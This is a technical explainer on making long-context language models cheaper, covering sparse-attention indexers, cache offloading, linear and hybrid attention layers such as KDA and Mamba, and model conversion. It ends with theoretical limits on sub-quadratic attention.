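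When Park and Hwu gave V4-Flash a million-token prompt on the same eight chips, scoring and choosing entries still took 53% of prefill time, 2.4 times as long as the sparse attention. DeepSeek based its published cost curves for V3.2 on benchmarks of its live service on NVIDIA H800 chips, converting the results to dollars at $2 per GPU-hour.

### Sharing the search between layers

Neighbouring layers often select similar tokens, so they don't all need to search separately. With *IndexCache* (2026), some layers reuse the selection that an earlier layer made. *LatentIndex* (2026) shares the indexer's keys between layers but lets each layer make its own selection. *Latent Sparse Attention* points out that such improvements reduce the indexer's computation only by a constant factor, so the work per query still grows linearly with the context.

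DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, takes sharing further. It drops HCA and lets layers reuse both cache entries and selections. In the upper half of the model, the first layer with an indexer scans the whole context and also marks the 2,048 most promising blocks of eight entries. Later indexers search only those 16,384 entries, however long the text is. DeepSeek calculates that lengthening the context from 4K to a million tokens increases the operations per generated token by only a quarter. That first layer still scans the whole context for each token, so the total computation still grows quadratically with the length of the text.

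The part of V4.1-Flash's cache that grows with the context takes only 890 bytes per token, or 0.89 GB for a million tokens. That would fit on a phone, but as with Kimi K2.5, the weights are the obstacle. The main network's 552 billion parameters would need about 310 GB at 4.5 bits each, and lookup tables hold another 196 billion parameters.

### Searching groups of tokens first

The indexer can also save work by searching in two stages. HISA, the method of Xu and colleagues, splits the context into blocks of 128 tokens and averages the indexer keys in each block. The indexer scores the averages, keeps the best 64 blocks and then scores the 8,192 tokens inside them. With a context of a million tokens, it computes about 16,000 scores per query instead of a million. Xu and colleagues tested HISA on V3.2 without retraining the model. On eight H200 chips, with prompts of 128K tokens, the average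 time to first token fell from 106 to 63 seconds.

A block's average can hide the few relevant tokens inside it, and this gets worse as the number of blocks grows, because only 64 can be selected. Park and Hwu measured what share of the full indexer's selections HISA recovered in GLM-5.3. With 8K candidate tokens, the share fell from 83.9% at a context of 16K tokens to 41.8% at 256K.

Park and Hwu's own method, AttentionIndex, groups tokens with similar indexer keys, wherever they are in the text. New tokens stay individually searchable until there are 1,024 of them. AttentionIndex then sorts them into groups of about 128, and it regroups the whole context every 16,384 tokens. On million-token prompts, GLM-5.3 processed 1.6 to 1.8 times as many tokens per second with AttentionIndex as with the full indexer. AttentionIndex selected 86.6% of the tokens that the full indexer selected, compared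 with 69.6% for a version of HISA that ran at about the same speed. At 256K tokens, however, maintaining the groups sometimes took more time than it saved.

How much the missed tokens matter depends on the task. With 24K candidates, GLM-5.3 scored as follows:

| Test | Full indexer | HISA | AttentionIndex |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER (synthetic tasks, mostly retrieval) | 81.8 | 62.6 | 77.5 |
| LongBench-v2 (reasoning over long texts) | 63.8 | 61.0 | 61.7 |

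HISA loses 19 points on RULER but fewer than three on LongBench-v2. Park and Hwu suggest that the model's reasoning ability may limit its LongBench-v2 score even when the right tokens are available. A developer who tested an indexer that uses less compute only on document questions could therefore miss most of the drop in performance.

### Recursive selection

Both of these methods still score every group, and the number of groups grows in proportion to the context. *Recursive Sparse Attention* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by searching a tree. A small learned component summarises every 16 consecutive tokens as one node, then every 16 nodes as one higher node, until the top level has at most 4,096 nodes. A context of a million tokens has two levels above the text, with 62,500 and 3,907 nodes.

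A query then works downwards:

1. It scores the 3,907 top nodes and selects 256, each of which covers 256 tokens.
2. It scores their 4,096 children and again selects 256.
3. It attends to the 4,096 tokens under those nodes.

The attention step also includes the summaries of the nodes that the query scored but didn't select, so skipped passages still contribute a little. In total, the query attends to 11,575 entries, 1.16% of the context. A context 16 times longer needs only one more level, so the work per query grows with the logarithm of the length. The total work for a text of length n is therefore proportional to n log n, which is sub-quadratic.

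The next table gives the approximate number of scores one query needs in one layer, calculated from each design's settings. The figures for Recursive Sparse Attention include the final 4,096 tokens, because those tokens go through the same scoring.

| Design | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4, CSA layer | 250,000 | 2,500,000 |
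| AttentionIndex, 16K candidates | 24,000 | 95,000 |
| HISA, 8K candidates | 16,000 | 86,000 |
| Recursive Sparse Attention | 12,000 | 15,000 |

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, using training texts of at most 32K tokens. On one H200 with a context of 524K tokens, prefill took 80 seconds, compared with 257 for full attention, and each generated token took about 6 milliseconds instead of 23. At 32K tokens, prefill was slightly slower than with full attention.

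The tree method's RULER score fell from 94.7 at 32K tokens to 60.5 at one million and 49.3 at two million. The next best method at one million tokens, full attention with adjusted positions, scored 40.0. Wang and colleagues trained every version of the model on short texts, though, so these results mainly show that the tree method works better at lengths the model wasn't trained on. They don't show how it compares with a large model trained at a million tokens.

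A tree search can also skip tokens that a full scan would score. If a top node scores badly, the search skips all 256 tokens beneath it. *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (2026) takes a similar approach and concedes that it isn't obvious in advance that a tree can find the right tokens accurately enough, since finding them exactly requires scoring the whole cache. Any claim of sub-quadratic selection, including the one for the commercial model SubQ, needs evidence of how the method avoids the full scan and what it misses as a result.

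*Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention* (Fu, Wang and Li, 2026) replaces the search with a router that assigns each arriving token to a few attention heads. Each head stores and reads only its own tokens. With 32 heads and 8 active per token, each head holds about a quarter of the text, and a query reads a sixteenth as many entries as in full attention with 32 heads. That fraction stays the same as the text grows, so total computation still grows quadratically with the text's length.

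### Skipped tokens still take up memory

Sparse attention reduces how much of the cache the model reads for each token, but the model usually has to keep the whole cache because a later token may need what this one skipped. *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* tested this by combining the cache entries selected by more and more queries. Each query used a small part of the cache, but together they eventually covered all of it. DSA increases storage because it adds indexer keys. DeepSeek-V4's cache is smaller because it merges entries and stores them in fewer bits.

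Software can, however, move the skipped cache entries to cheaper memory. The indexer chooses entries before attention reads any, so the software can fetch only those. *HiSparse* (2026) keeps the indexer keys on the GPU and most of the cache entries, which are larger, in the computer's main memory. It also keeps a small GPU buffer of recently used entries, because successive tokens often select the same ones. This works less well during prefill, when the model processes many queries at once and together they select entries from much more of the text.

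Once the main cache has been moved out of GPU memory, V4-Flash's 8-bit indexer keys take up 7.2 times as much of that memory as HiSparse's buffer at 512K tokens, according to *LeanSparse* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The paper's system moves the full keys to main memory too and leaves a 32-byte code for each on the GPU, a quarter of the original size. The codes alone recover only 77% of the indexer's choices, so the system uses them to pick 2,048 candidates, fetches any full keys it needs and then chooses the final 512, which recovers 99.5%. On four H100 chips with contexts of 950K tokens, it ran 2.95 times as many requests at once as HiSparse and produced 2.14 times the total output.

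Those gains matter most to a company serving many users. A single user running V4-Flash would save little memory, since the cache for a million tokens takes up about 3.5 GB, while the model's 284 billion parameters take up about 160 GB.

For a small model with an ordinary cache, moving the cache to main memory could help much more. At a million tokens, Qwen3-4B's cache takes 137 GiB, while its weights take only 7.5 GiB. Wang and colleagues kept the exact entries in main memory and the tree's upper levels, which were less than 7% of the full cache's size, on the GPU. Each generated token needed at most 576 MiB of exact entries, regardless of context length. Generating a token took 8.35 milliseconds when spare GPU memory held part of the text, and 19.8 milliseconds when it didn't. Full attention took 177 milliseconds because it had to copy in everything that didn't fit on the GPU. These times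 are for an H200, and a desktop would also need about 137 GiB of main memory to hold the same cache.

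## Linear attention and hybrid models

Sparse attention reads less of the cache, but the cache keeps growing. A linear-attention layer replaces the cache with a fixed-size matrix that compresses the earlier context. It updates this matrix once per token, so its memory and its work per token stay the same however long the text becomes. A fixed amount of memory can't hold everything in a long text, so most recent designs are hybrids, which use linear attention in most layers and keep a few layers that can read the whole context.

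### Turning the past into one matrix

Full attention computes exp(qₜ·kₛ/√d) to determine how much token t should draw on token s. This calculation needs both the query and the key, and each later token brings a new query, so the software has to keep every key.

Linear attention drops the exponential and uses the plain product qₜ·kₛ as the weight. Some versions first pass the query and the key through a simple function, but they do this separately, so the argument stays the same. As Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, show, the sum over earlier tokens can then be rearranged:

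Σₛ (qₜ·kₛ) vₛ = (Σₛ kₛvₛᵀ)ᵀ qₜ

Here kₛvₛᵀ is a table with d rows and d columns. The entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of the key times the j-th number of the value. The sum in brackets on the right contains no query, so the software can build it up as the tokens arrive. If S stands for this sum, each token takes one write and one read:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ

Ignoring the mask, linear attention computes Q(KᵀV) instead of (QKᵀ)V. This replaces the intermediate n × n table of scores with a d × d table. Many recent versions also omit softmax's division by the total.

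When keys and values have 128 numbers each, S has 16,384 entries per head. A KV cache reaches that size after 64 tokens and keeps growing.

Updating S one token at a time would leave most of a GPU idle during prefill, so software splits the prompt into chunks, compares tokens directly within each chunk and passes only the matrix S from one chunk to the next. The chunks have a fixed length, so the total work still grows in proportion to the prompt's length.

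### How similar keys interfere

Suppose each key has two numbers and each value is a single number, so S is a column of two numbers. Token A has the key (1, 0) and the value 5. Token B has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 10. Both keys have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6, so they are fairly similar.

1. Write A: S = 5 × (1, 0) = (5, 0).
2. Write B: S = (5, 0) + 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (11, 8).
3. Read with A's key: 1 × 11 + 0 × 8 = 11. The correct value was 5.
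4. Read with B's key: 0.6 × 11 + 0.8 × 8 = 13. The correct value was 10.

Each reading contains the right value plus 0.6 times the other one. Full attention can avoid this by making its scores larger. If the query for A is ten times as long, the scores are 10 and 6 (leaving out the division by √d), softmax gives A a weight of 0.98, and the output is 5.09. In linear attention, a longer query multiplies both values by the same factor, so their proportions don't change.

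Interference disappears only if all the keys are at right angles to each other. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a technical guide by the developers of a model-serving program, points out that at most 128 keys can meet this condition when each key has 128 numbers. Once a head has stored more associations than that, some interference is unavoidable, and the designs below differ in how they limit it.

### Decay, the delta rule and their combinations

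The simplest repair is decay, which shrinks the old contents before each write:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

The layer computes αₜ, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token and multiplies its stored entries by it. This reduces interference by fading old entries, including useful ones. At a constant α of 0.99, 37% of an entry remains after 100 tokens.

DeltaNet uses the delta rule instead. Before writing, it reads what the matrix already returns for the new key and then writes only the error:

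Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ)ᵀ

The layer also computes the write strength, βₜ, from the token. In the example, S is (5, 0) when B arrives. Reading with B's key gives 3 instead of 10, so the error is 7. With βₜ = 1, the layer adds 7 × (0.6, 0.8) to S, which makes it (9.2, 5.6). Reading with B's key now gives 10.

The delta rule is especially useful when a fact changes. If a text gives someone's address and later gives a new one, plain linear attention adds the second value to the first and returns a blend. For a key of length 1, the delta rule returns (1 − β) times the old value plus β times the new one, so β = 1 replaces the old value completely.

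DeltaNet corrects one association at a time, but it can't clear out old material in general. Gated DeltaNet adds decay, and measures the error after the decay:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜ(vₜ − αₜSₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ)ᵀ

The table compares the four rules on the same two tokens, with α = 0.5 and β = 1 where they apply.

| Rule | S after both writes | Reading A (should be 5) | Reading B (should be 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
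| Plain sum | (11, 8) | 11 | 13 |
| Decay | (8.5, 8) | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| Delta rule | (9.2, 5.6) | 9.2 | 10 |
| Gated DeltaNet | (7.6, 6.8) | 7.6 | 10 |

The delta rule makes the newest entry exact, but the reading for A is still wrong. Decay brings A's reading closer to 5 only by coincidence, because it removes half of A's own value and the rest of the reading comes from B.

Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from Moonshot AI, gives each row of the matrix its own rate of decay:

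Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) Diag(αₜ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

In KDA, αₜ is a list of numbers, one for each position, or channel, in the key. Diag(αₜ) multiplies each row of S by its own number, and the remaining terms apply the delta rule. Suppose S is (5, 3) and only the first number is still useful. Gated DeltaNet with α = 0.5 reduces S to (2.5, 1.5), but KDA with α = (1, 0.1) reduces it to (5, 0.3). If all the numbers in αₜ are equal, KDA is the same as Gated DeltaNet.

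In KDA, a single β still controls both how much old content the layer erases and how much new content it writes. Gated DeltaNet-2 replaces β with two vectors, one that controls erasing for each key channel and one that controls writing for each value channel.

### Mamba

Mamba came from state-space models, a line of research that describes a sequence by a hidden state changing over time. Its equations nevertheless belong to the same family. Liang and Song (2026), in *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics*, give the update for Mamba-2 as

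hₜ = αₜhₜ₋₁ + ΔₜBₜxₜ

with output Cₜᵀhₜ. Here B acts as the key, x as the value and C as the query, while Δₜ sets the strength of the write. Mamba-2 is therefore linear attention with decay. Mamba-1 differs mainly in giving each number in the state its own decay rate.

Mamba-3 also rotates the state. It groups the state's numbers into pairs and, for each pair, replaces αₜ with ρₜR(θₜ), where ρₜ is the decay and R(θₜ) rotates the pair by an angle that depends on the token.

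Rotation helps a model track a changing condition, such as whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The model can turn a pair by 180 degrees at every 1, so that the pair's direction shows whether the count is odd. Decay alone can shrink the pair but never reverse it. Liang and Song report a scaled accuracy of 100% on this task for Mamba-3 and 3.9% for Mamba-2. On counting in threes, Mamba-3 scored 95.3% and Mamba-2 scored 0.04%.

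The benefit for ordinary text is less clear. Liang and Song trained small models with and without rotation on 2K-token texts. Rotation improved next-token prediction on longer books. On LongBench-E, a set of long-document tasks, it raised the score of a 444-million-parameter model from 10.6 to 13.2 but didn't help a 187-million-parameter one. These scores are all very low, so they are weak evidence about models that people would use.

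KDA in its usual form can't rotate its state either. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can if αₜ may contain negative numbers and β may go up to 2. The delta rule then acts as one reflection and the decay as another, and two reflections make a rotation. This change improved performance on tracking tasks and kept 96–97% of KDA's speed. In a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, it performed about as well as ordinary KDA.

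### Does separate decay per channel help?

Yandex, the Russian technology company, compared KDA with Gated DeltaNet while designing an open-weight model with 80 billion parameters. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Alice AI Team, 2026) reports that switching to KDA reduced the training loss by about 0.02 in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. Scores rose by about 2 to 6 points in mathematics, 5 points on the knowledge and reasoning test MMLU-Pro, and 2 to 4 points on educational tasks and information extraction.

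A second Yandex test suggests caution about the size of these gains. Yandex trained a model with all its architectural changes, including KDA, on 2 trillion tokens and compared it with the Qwen3-Next design, which uses Gated DeltaNet. The Yandex model's overall average was only 1.7 points higher, and its mathematics average was 0.7 points lower. The test doesn't isolate KDA's effect because several things changed at once, but it gives no sign that the gain in mathematics carried over.

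Cerruti and colleagues also found an advantage for KDA, which gave the lowest loss in their tests of models with 350 million parameters trained on 15 billion tokens. A model made entirely of Gated DeltaNet layers trained fastest. They didn't measure how fast the models generate text.

The two rules use almost the same amount of memory because both keep a matrix of the same size. A buyer comparing two downloadable models would learn more from their scores than from which rule each model uses.

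### Why builders keep some full-attention layers

Because of interference, models made only of linear layers are worse at retrieving exact items from a long text. Full attention keeps every key and value separately, so even a few full-attention layers let the model look something up. The linear layers above and below them still mix information between tokens efficiently.

In *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, Liu, He and Qiu (2026) examined what each kind of attention does in models of up to 1 billion parameters, with some checks at 3 billion. A minority of full-attention heads roughly located relevant tokens anywhere in the text, and the other heads, which favoured nearby tokens, reduced the noise. Cerruti and colleagues also found that hybrids generally predicted text better than purely linear models but trained more slowly.

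The other common choice for the layers without full attention is a sliding window. Liu and colleagues found that hybrids with sliding windows performed better on texts longer than any in their training data, but hybrids with linear attention performed better once both types had been trained on long texts. Developers who can train on long texts therefore have a reason to prefer linear attention.

Many hybrids have three linear layers for every full-attention layer. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (Batista, Vatai and Wahib, 2026) lists the layer counts for the Qwen3.5 models in its study, which are made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The table gives these counts alongside those for the Yandex model and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

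| Model | Linear layers | Full-attention layers | Linear design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 24 | 8 | Gated DeltaNet |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48 | 16 | Gated DeltaNet |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 12 | Gated DeltaNet |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B | 36 | 12 | KDA |
| Kimi K3 | 69 | 24 | KDA |

The exact 3:1 ratio doesn't seem to be special. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (Lan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested ratios of 6:1, 3:1 and 1:1 on one model. As the share of full attention grew, the model's score on RULER, the set of synthetic long-text tests, rose steadily towards that of the original full-attention model. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that favours about 3:1, and their own test of ratios also favoured it in most cases, but that test mixed two kinds of full attention. The ratio is a compromise between quality and efficiency, and a developer who cares most about retrieval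 could reasonably keep more full-attention layers.

### What a 3:1 mix saves

A layer with full attention does 4 × Hq × d × n operations per generated token. A KDA layer does roughly 7 × Hq × d², because in each head it decays a d × d matrix, reads it, corrects it and reads it again. With d = 128, the KDA layer does less work once the context exceeds about 224 tokens, and beyond a few thousand tokens its work is negligible by comparison.

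In a 3:1 mix, the quadratic term and the growing cache therefore both fall to a quarter of their size under full attention. GLM-4.7, the model used earlier to calculate the crossover points for full attention, has 92 layers, so a 3:1 version would have 23 full-attention layers and 69 linear ones. The table leaves out the linear layers' computation, which adds about 1% to the computation outside attention, and their matrices, which would take a fixed 0.4 GB at 32 bits per number.

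| Context (tokens) | Prefill work, compared with the original | 16-bit cache, original | 16-bit cache, 3:1 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80% | 3.8 GB | 0.9 GB |
| 100,000 | 42% | 38 GB | 9.4 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 27% | 377 GB | 94 GB |

In a 3:1 hybrid, the prefill work never falls below 25% of the original, however long the context, because the remaining full-attention layers still compare every token with every earlier one. Doubling the prompt from one to two million tokens would still multiply the hybrid's total work by 3.8. With the same attention computation during prefill, the hybrid can process a prompt twice as long, since a quarter of (2n)² is n². With the same cache size, it can handle a context four times as long.

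A model with a fixed number of full-attention layers is therefore still quadratic in context length, and its cache still grows linearly. The terms "linear" and "sub-quadratic" accurately describe only its linear layers.

An earlier Moonshot AI model, Kimi Linear, used the same ratio. According to jianyuh (2025), it reduced the KV cache by up to 75%, matching the calculation, and produced six times as many tokens per second at a million tokens of context. This speedup is larger than the fourfold cache saving alone would give, probably because a smaller cache also lets a server process more requests at once. One person running the model locally would therefore probably see a smaller gain.

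### Inside Kimi K3

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, uses this design and has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of which are active for each token. It has 93 layers, arranged as 23 groups of three KDA layers followed by one multi-head latent attention (MLA) layer, with one more MLA layer at the end. The MLA layers store a compressed vector for each token and attend to the whole context.

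SGLang's memory figures follow from the model's dimensions. Each MLA layer stores 576 numbers per token at 16 bits each, or 1,152 bytes. The 24 MLA layers need about 27 KB per token, or about 27 GB for a million tokens. If all 93 layers used MLA, the same context would need about 105 GB.

Each KDA layer has 96 heads, and each head has a 128 × 128 matrix. The 69 layers together hold about 108.5 million numbers, which take 434 MB at 32 bits each. This matches SGLang's figure of 54 MB per GPU on a server with eight GPUs. MLA caches for the same 69 layers would reach 434 MB at about 5,500 tokens, so KDA uses less memory than MLA only in conversations longer than that.

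Unlike most transformers, K3 doesn't add information about each token's position to the queries and keys, because its KDA layers already encode word order. An older entry in a KDA matrix has gone through more decay and more corrections than a recent one, which indicates how far back it was. Moonshot AI prevents any number in αₜ from falling below about 0.007, which keeps the arithmetic in a range that the GPU's fastest circuits can handle.

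Two other parts of K3, outside attention, aim to improve efficiency or quality. Each mixture-of-experts layer runs every token through two shared experts and 16 selected from a pool of 896. The selected experts work on vectors of half the usual width, which halves the size of their weights. Attention residuals let each layer draw on saved summaries of earlier layers' output, which increases latency by less than 2%. Moonshot AI reports in its announcement on Kimi (2026) that these changes, together with better data and training methods, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor. That figure doesn't show how much KDA contributed.

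Linear layers make it harder to reuse earlier computation. A KV cache only gains entries, so if a user edits a message halfway through a conversation, the software can cut the cache back to that point and continue. A KDA matrix changes with every token, so it can't be cut back this way. SGLang saves read-only copies of the matrix at intervals and gives each new branch of the conversation its own copy to change. A local program that doesn't save such copies has to process the conversation again from the start.

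In November 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which combines linear and sparse attention. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* explains that the model keeps the 69 KDA layers and replaces the attention in the other 24 with DeepSeek Sparse Attention. Those 24 layers still need a cache that grows with context length, and their indexer's compute still grows quadratically, though it is smaller than full attention's.

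Even so, K3 is too large for a personal machine. Its cache for 100,000 tokens would fit on an ordinary laptop, but its 2.8 trillion weights would not fit even on a 512 GB desktop.

### Converting an existing model

Training a hybrid from scratch is expensive, so researchers also convert existing full-attention models into hybrids. They keep most of the weights, replace some attention layers with linear ones and train the result to behave like the original.

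A developer first has to decide which layers keep full attention. Keeping full attention in eight of 32 layers allows about 10.5 million combinations, too many to test one by one. The simplest approach is to keep it in every fourth layer. Other methods replace or restore one layer at a time and measure the effect, but they miss cases where two layers do similar jobs and the model needs only one of them.

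Lan and colleagues' method, FlashMorph, considers all the layers together:

1. Train a linear replacement for every attention layer. The original model stays frozen, and each replacement learns to reproduce the output of the layer it would replace.
2. Run both versions of each layer side by side and mix their outputs: H = α × H_full + (1 − α) × H_linear. Every layer has its own α, which starts at 1.
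3. Give the model long texts with random passkeys hidden in them, and adjust only the α values. The training objective penalises any difference from the original model's internal results where it gives the answer. It also adds a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the α values, which pushes layers towards linear attention.
4. Keep full attention in the layers with the largest α values and use the linear replacements elsewhere.
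5. Train the hybrid to match the probabilities that the original model assigns to each next token, then train it further on long texts.

Step 5 is a form of distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs. The original model's probabilities carry more information than the text alone, because they also show how likely other continuations were.

#### What conversion costs

FlashMorph used 20 million tokens and 2.1 GPU-hours to choose the layers for a version of Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters. The three other methods that Lan and colleagues compared took between 15 and 2,561 GPU-hours. This reduction applies only to choosing the layers. For training, FlashMorph follows the procedure of an earlier method, HALO. Batista and colleagues list HALO at 2.3 billion tokens, over a hundred times as many as FlashMorph needs to choose the layers.

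The compute needed for other conversions varies widely. Batista and colleagues report that LoLCATs used 454 NVIDIA H100 GPU-hours to convert Llama 3.1 405B by adjusting a small number of added weights. Jet-Nemotron used 18,328 H100 GPU-hours and 600 billion tokens to produce a model with about 2 billion parameters, which ran 12 times as fast as its base model at a context of 64K tokens.

There is little evidence that large models converted using limited training perform well on long contexts. In LoLCATs' only long-context test, a converted 8-billion-parameter model had to find a passkey in 8K tokens, and it failed unless the developers had trained it on that same task.

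#### What a converted model loses

The next table compares the original 1.7-billion-parameter model with two Gated DeltaNet hybrids at a 3:1 ratio. SQuAD, FDA and SWDE require the model to extract facts from a supplied text.

| Test | Original | Evenly spaced full layers | Layers chosen by FlashMorph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense, average of five tests | 62.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| SQuAD | 39.8 | 48.2 | 54.3 |
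| FDA | 79.0 | 59.2 | 74.1 |
| SWDE | 85.1 | 78.9 | 82.2 |
| Average of the three extraction tests | 67.9 | 62.1 | 70.2 |

The average extraction score rose after conversion only because the SQuAD score did. The FlashMorph version lost 4.9 and 2.9 points on the other two tests. The hybrids also received training that the original didn't, which probably explains at least some of the SQuAD gain. Common-sense scores barely depend on which layers a developer replaces, so they are a poor check on a converted model.

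A smaller model, with 600 million parameters, lost more on the extraction tests. Its average fell from 68.9 to 62.1 with FlashMorph and to 52.7 with evenly spaced layers, while its common-sense scores stayed about the same.

Conversion can also extend the usable context. In a harder version of the passkey test, the original 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 96.4% at 64K tokens and zero at 128K. A hybrid with a different linear design and treatment of position scored 95.4% at 64K, 94.4% at 128K and 73.2% at 256K. The hybrid had trained on long texts, so this result doesn't show that linear layers retrieve better than full-attention layers.

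In speed tests on a single GPU, the hybrid was about as fast as the original on short prompts. Its prefill was 2.24 times as fast at 128K tokens and 2.81 times at 256K, below the theoretical maximum of 4. When generating long outputs, it was 1.56 times as fast at 256K tokens and 2.07 times at 512K.

All of these quality results come from models far smaller than the ones people would use in place of a frontier service. It isn't clear whether the same loss, or the same choice of layers, would apply to a model with 100 billion parameters.

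### Speeding up a hybrid without retraining

The remaining full-attention layers become the main limit on generation speed at long contexts. Batista and colleagues measured this on Qwen3.5-4B, running four requests at once on an NVIDIA A100. The model averaged 472 tokens per second across the four requests for 16K-token outputs, but only 218 for 256K-token outputs, even though three-quarters of its layers do the same amount of work per token at any length.

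The method applies sparse attention to the full-attention layers during decoding and leaves the weights unchanged. Each modified layer reads three parts of the cache: the first 256 tokens, a window of recent tokens, and 32-token pages that seem relevant to the query. The software stores the smallest and largest value in each channel of a page's keys and uses them to estimate how well the page could match the query. It selects pages only once every 32 tokens because scoring them takes time.

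An automatic search, which took 9 to 58 GPU-hours per model, sets the window and the number of selected tokens separately for each layer. On Qwen3.5-4B, using the same setting in every layer worked nearly as well. With a window of 256 and 1,024 selected tokens, speed stayed at 478 tokens per second as the context grew from 16K to 256K tokens, and at 256K this was 2.2 times the original speed. Across 21 long-context datasets, the average score fell by 0.4 points and no score fell by more than 3. The fastest setting from the search was only slightly faster, and it lost more than 3 points on three datasets.

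The accuracy tests used texts of at most about 64K tokens, where the uniform setting was only 1.25 times as fast, so they don't show whether quality holds at the lengths where the method saves the most time. At 16K tokens, most of the models tested ran at about the same speed or slower.

This method has no effect on prefill or on the size of the cache. It also gives little speedup when reading weights takes up much of a model's running time. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, uses all 27 billion of its parameters for every token, and the best setting in the speed tests made it only 1.11 times as fast at 64K.

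## Testing whether a cheaper model still recalls its context

Sparse attention can skip the tokens that matter, and linear attention can blur them together. Theory shows that some loss of information is unavoidable in the worst case, but only tests can show how much a particular model loses on ordinary text. Some of the most popular tests fail to detect this loss.

### What a fixed-size memory can't hold

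A memory of M bits has at most 2ᴹ possible states, and there are Dᴸ possible lists of L tokens from a vocabulary of D tokens. If there are more lists than states, at least two lists leave the memory in the same state. The model must then give the same answer for both, so it gets at least one wrong.

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on how well a model with a fixed-size memory can copy a list. If every list of L tokens from a vocabulary of D is equally likely, a model with M bits of memory copies the list correctly with a probability of at most 2ᴹ/Dᴸ. For example, a memory of 1,000 32-bit numbers holds 32,000 bits. One random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so the memory can hold about 2,050 tokens. With one more token, the best possible model would copy the whole list correctly about once in 40,000 tries.

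A KV cache avoids this limit because it grows with the list. Jelassi and colleagues show that a two-layer transformer can copy very long lists by finding the earlier place where the last few tokens occurred and outputting the token that came next. This fails only if the same few tokens occur more than once in the list.

For large models, the limit is very high. The linear layers of Kimi K3 hold 108.5 million numbers, or about 3.5 billion bits. If the model could use every bit perfectly, it could store more than 200 million random tokens, and even more tokens of ordinary text, which is more predictable. Interference between similar keys causes errors long before that point. Lack of space is therefore unlikely to be the reason a large linear model forgets a fact from a 10,000-token document.

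### What the complexity results rule out

Other theoretical results concern time. Alman and Song (2023), in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries*, studied how fast any algorithm could approximate attention when the keys are short, with a length proportional to log n for n tokens. They found a threshold in the size of the numbers in the queries and keys:

- If all the numbers are much smaller than √(log n), an algorithm can approximate attention very accurately in nearly linear time.
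- If the numbers can be about as large as √(log n), no algorithm can guarantee the same accuracy in n¹·⁹⁹ steps, or with any other fixed exponent below 2. This part depends on an assumption discussed below.

Small numbers help because they make the attention weights nearly equal. *Support Basis*, by Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues, reports that models rarely meet this condition in practice.

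*Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (Alman and Yu, 2024) studies the task of finding the two least similar of n documents, rather than the attention formula. The input lists which key words each document contains. Under the same assumption, no sub-quadratic method, including sparse attention and Mamba, can do this once the input is large enough. A single attention head with small networks before and after it can solve a version of the task, deciding whether any pair's similarity falls below a given threshold.

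*Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) extends the limit to very rough approximations. If all the values lie between 0 and 1, always answering 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. The paper shows that no sub-quadratic algorithm can guarantee a smaller maximum error on every input. It also proves a similar result for sparse attention. Even if one token holds most of the attention weight and the software has indexed the cache in advance, no method can guarantee finding that token without work almost proportional to the length of the context.

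#### The assumption turned out to be false

These impossibility results all assume the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), a conjecture about a problem called k-SAT. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most k variables. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under SETH, no algorithm can do substantially better as k grows. The proofs show that a fast enough algorithm for attention would also give a fast algorithm for k-SAT, which would contradict SETH.

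*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) recounts how OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted SETH in October 2026. Both found algorithms that solve k-SAT in 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ steps, so the exponent grows more slowly than n. A proof checker has verified the result in Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and that result alone is enough to refute SETH.

The earlier proofs therefore no longer show that attention needs quadratic time, but the new algorithms don't provide a faster way to compute it. They are also useless in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store.

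A different assumption might restore some of the limits. Alman and Yu also showed that an attention head can decide whether any two vectors in a set are at right angles, which is called the orthogonal vectors problem. If that problem needs quadratic time, so does exact attention. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) considers other hypotheses that could replace the refuted ones.

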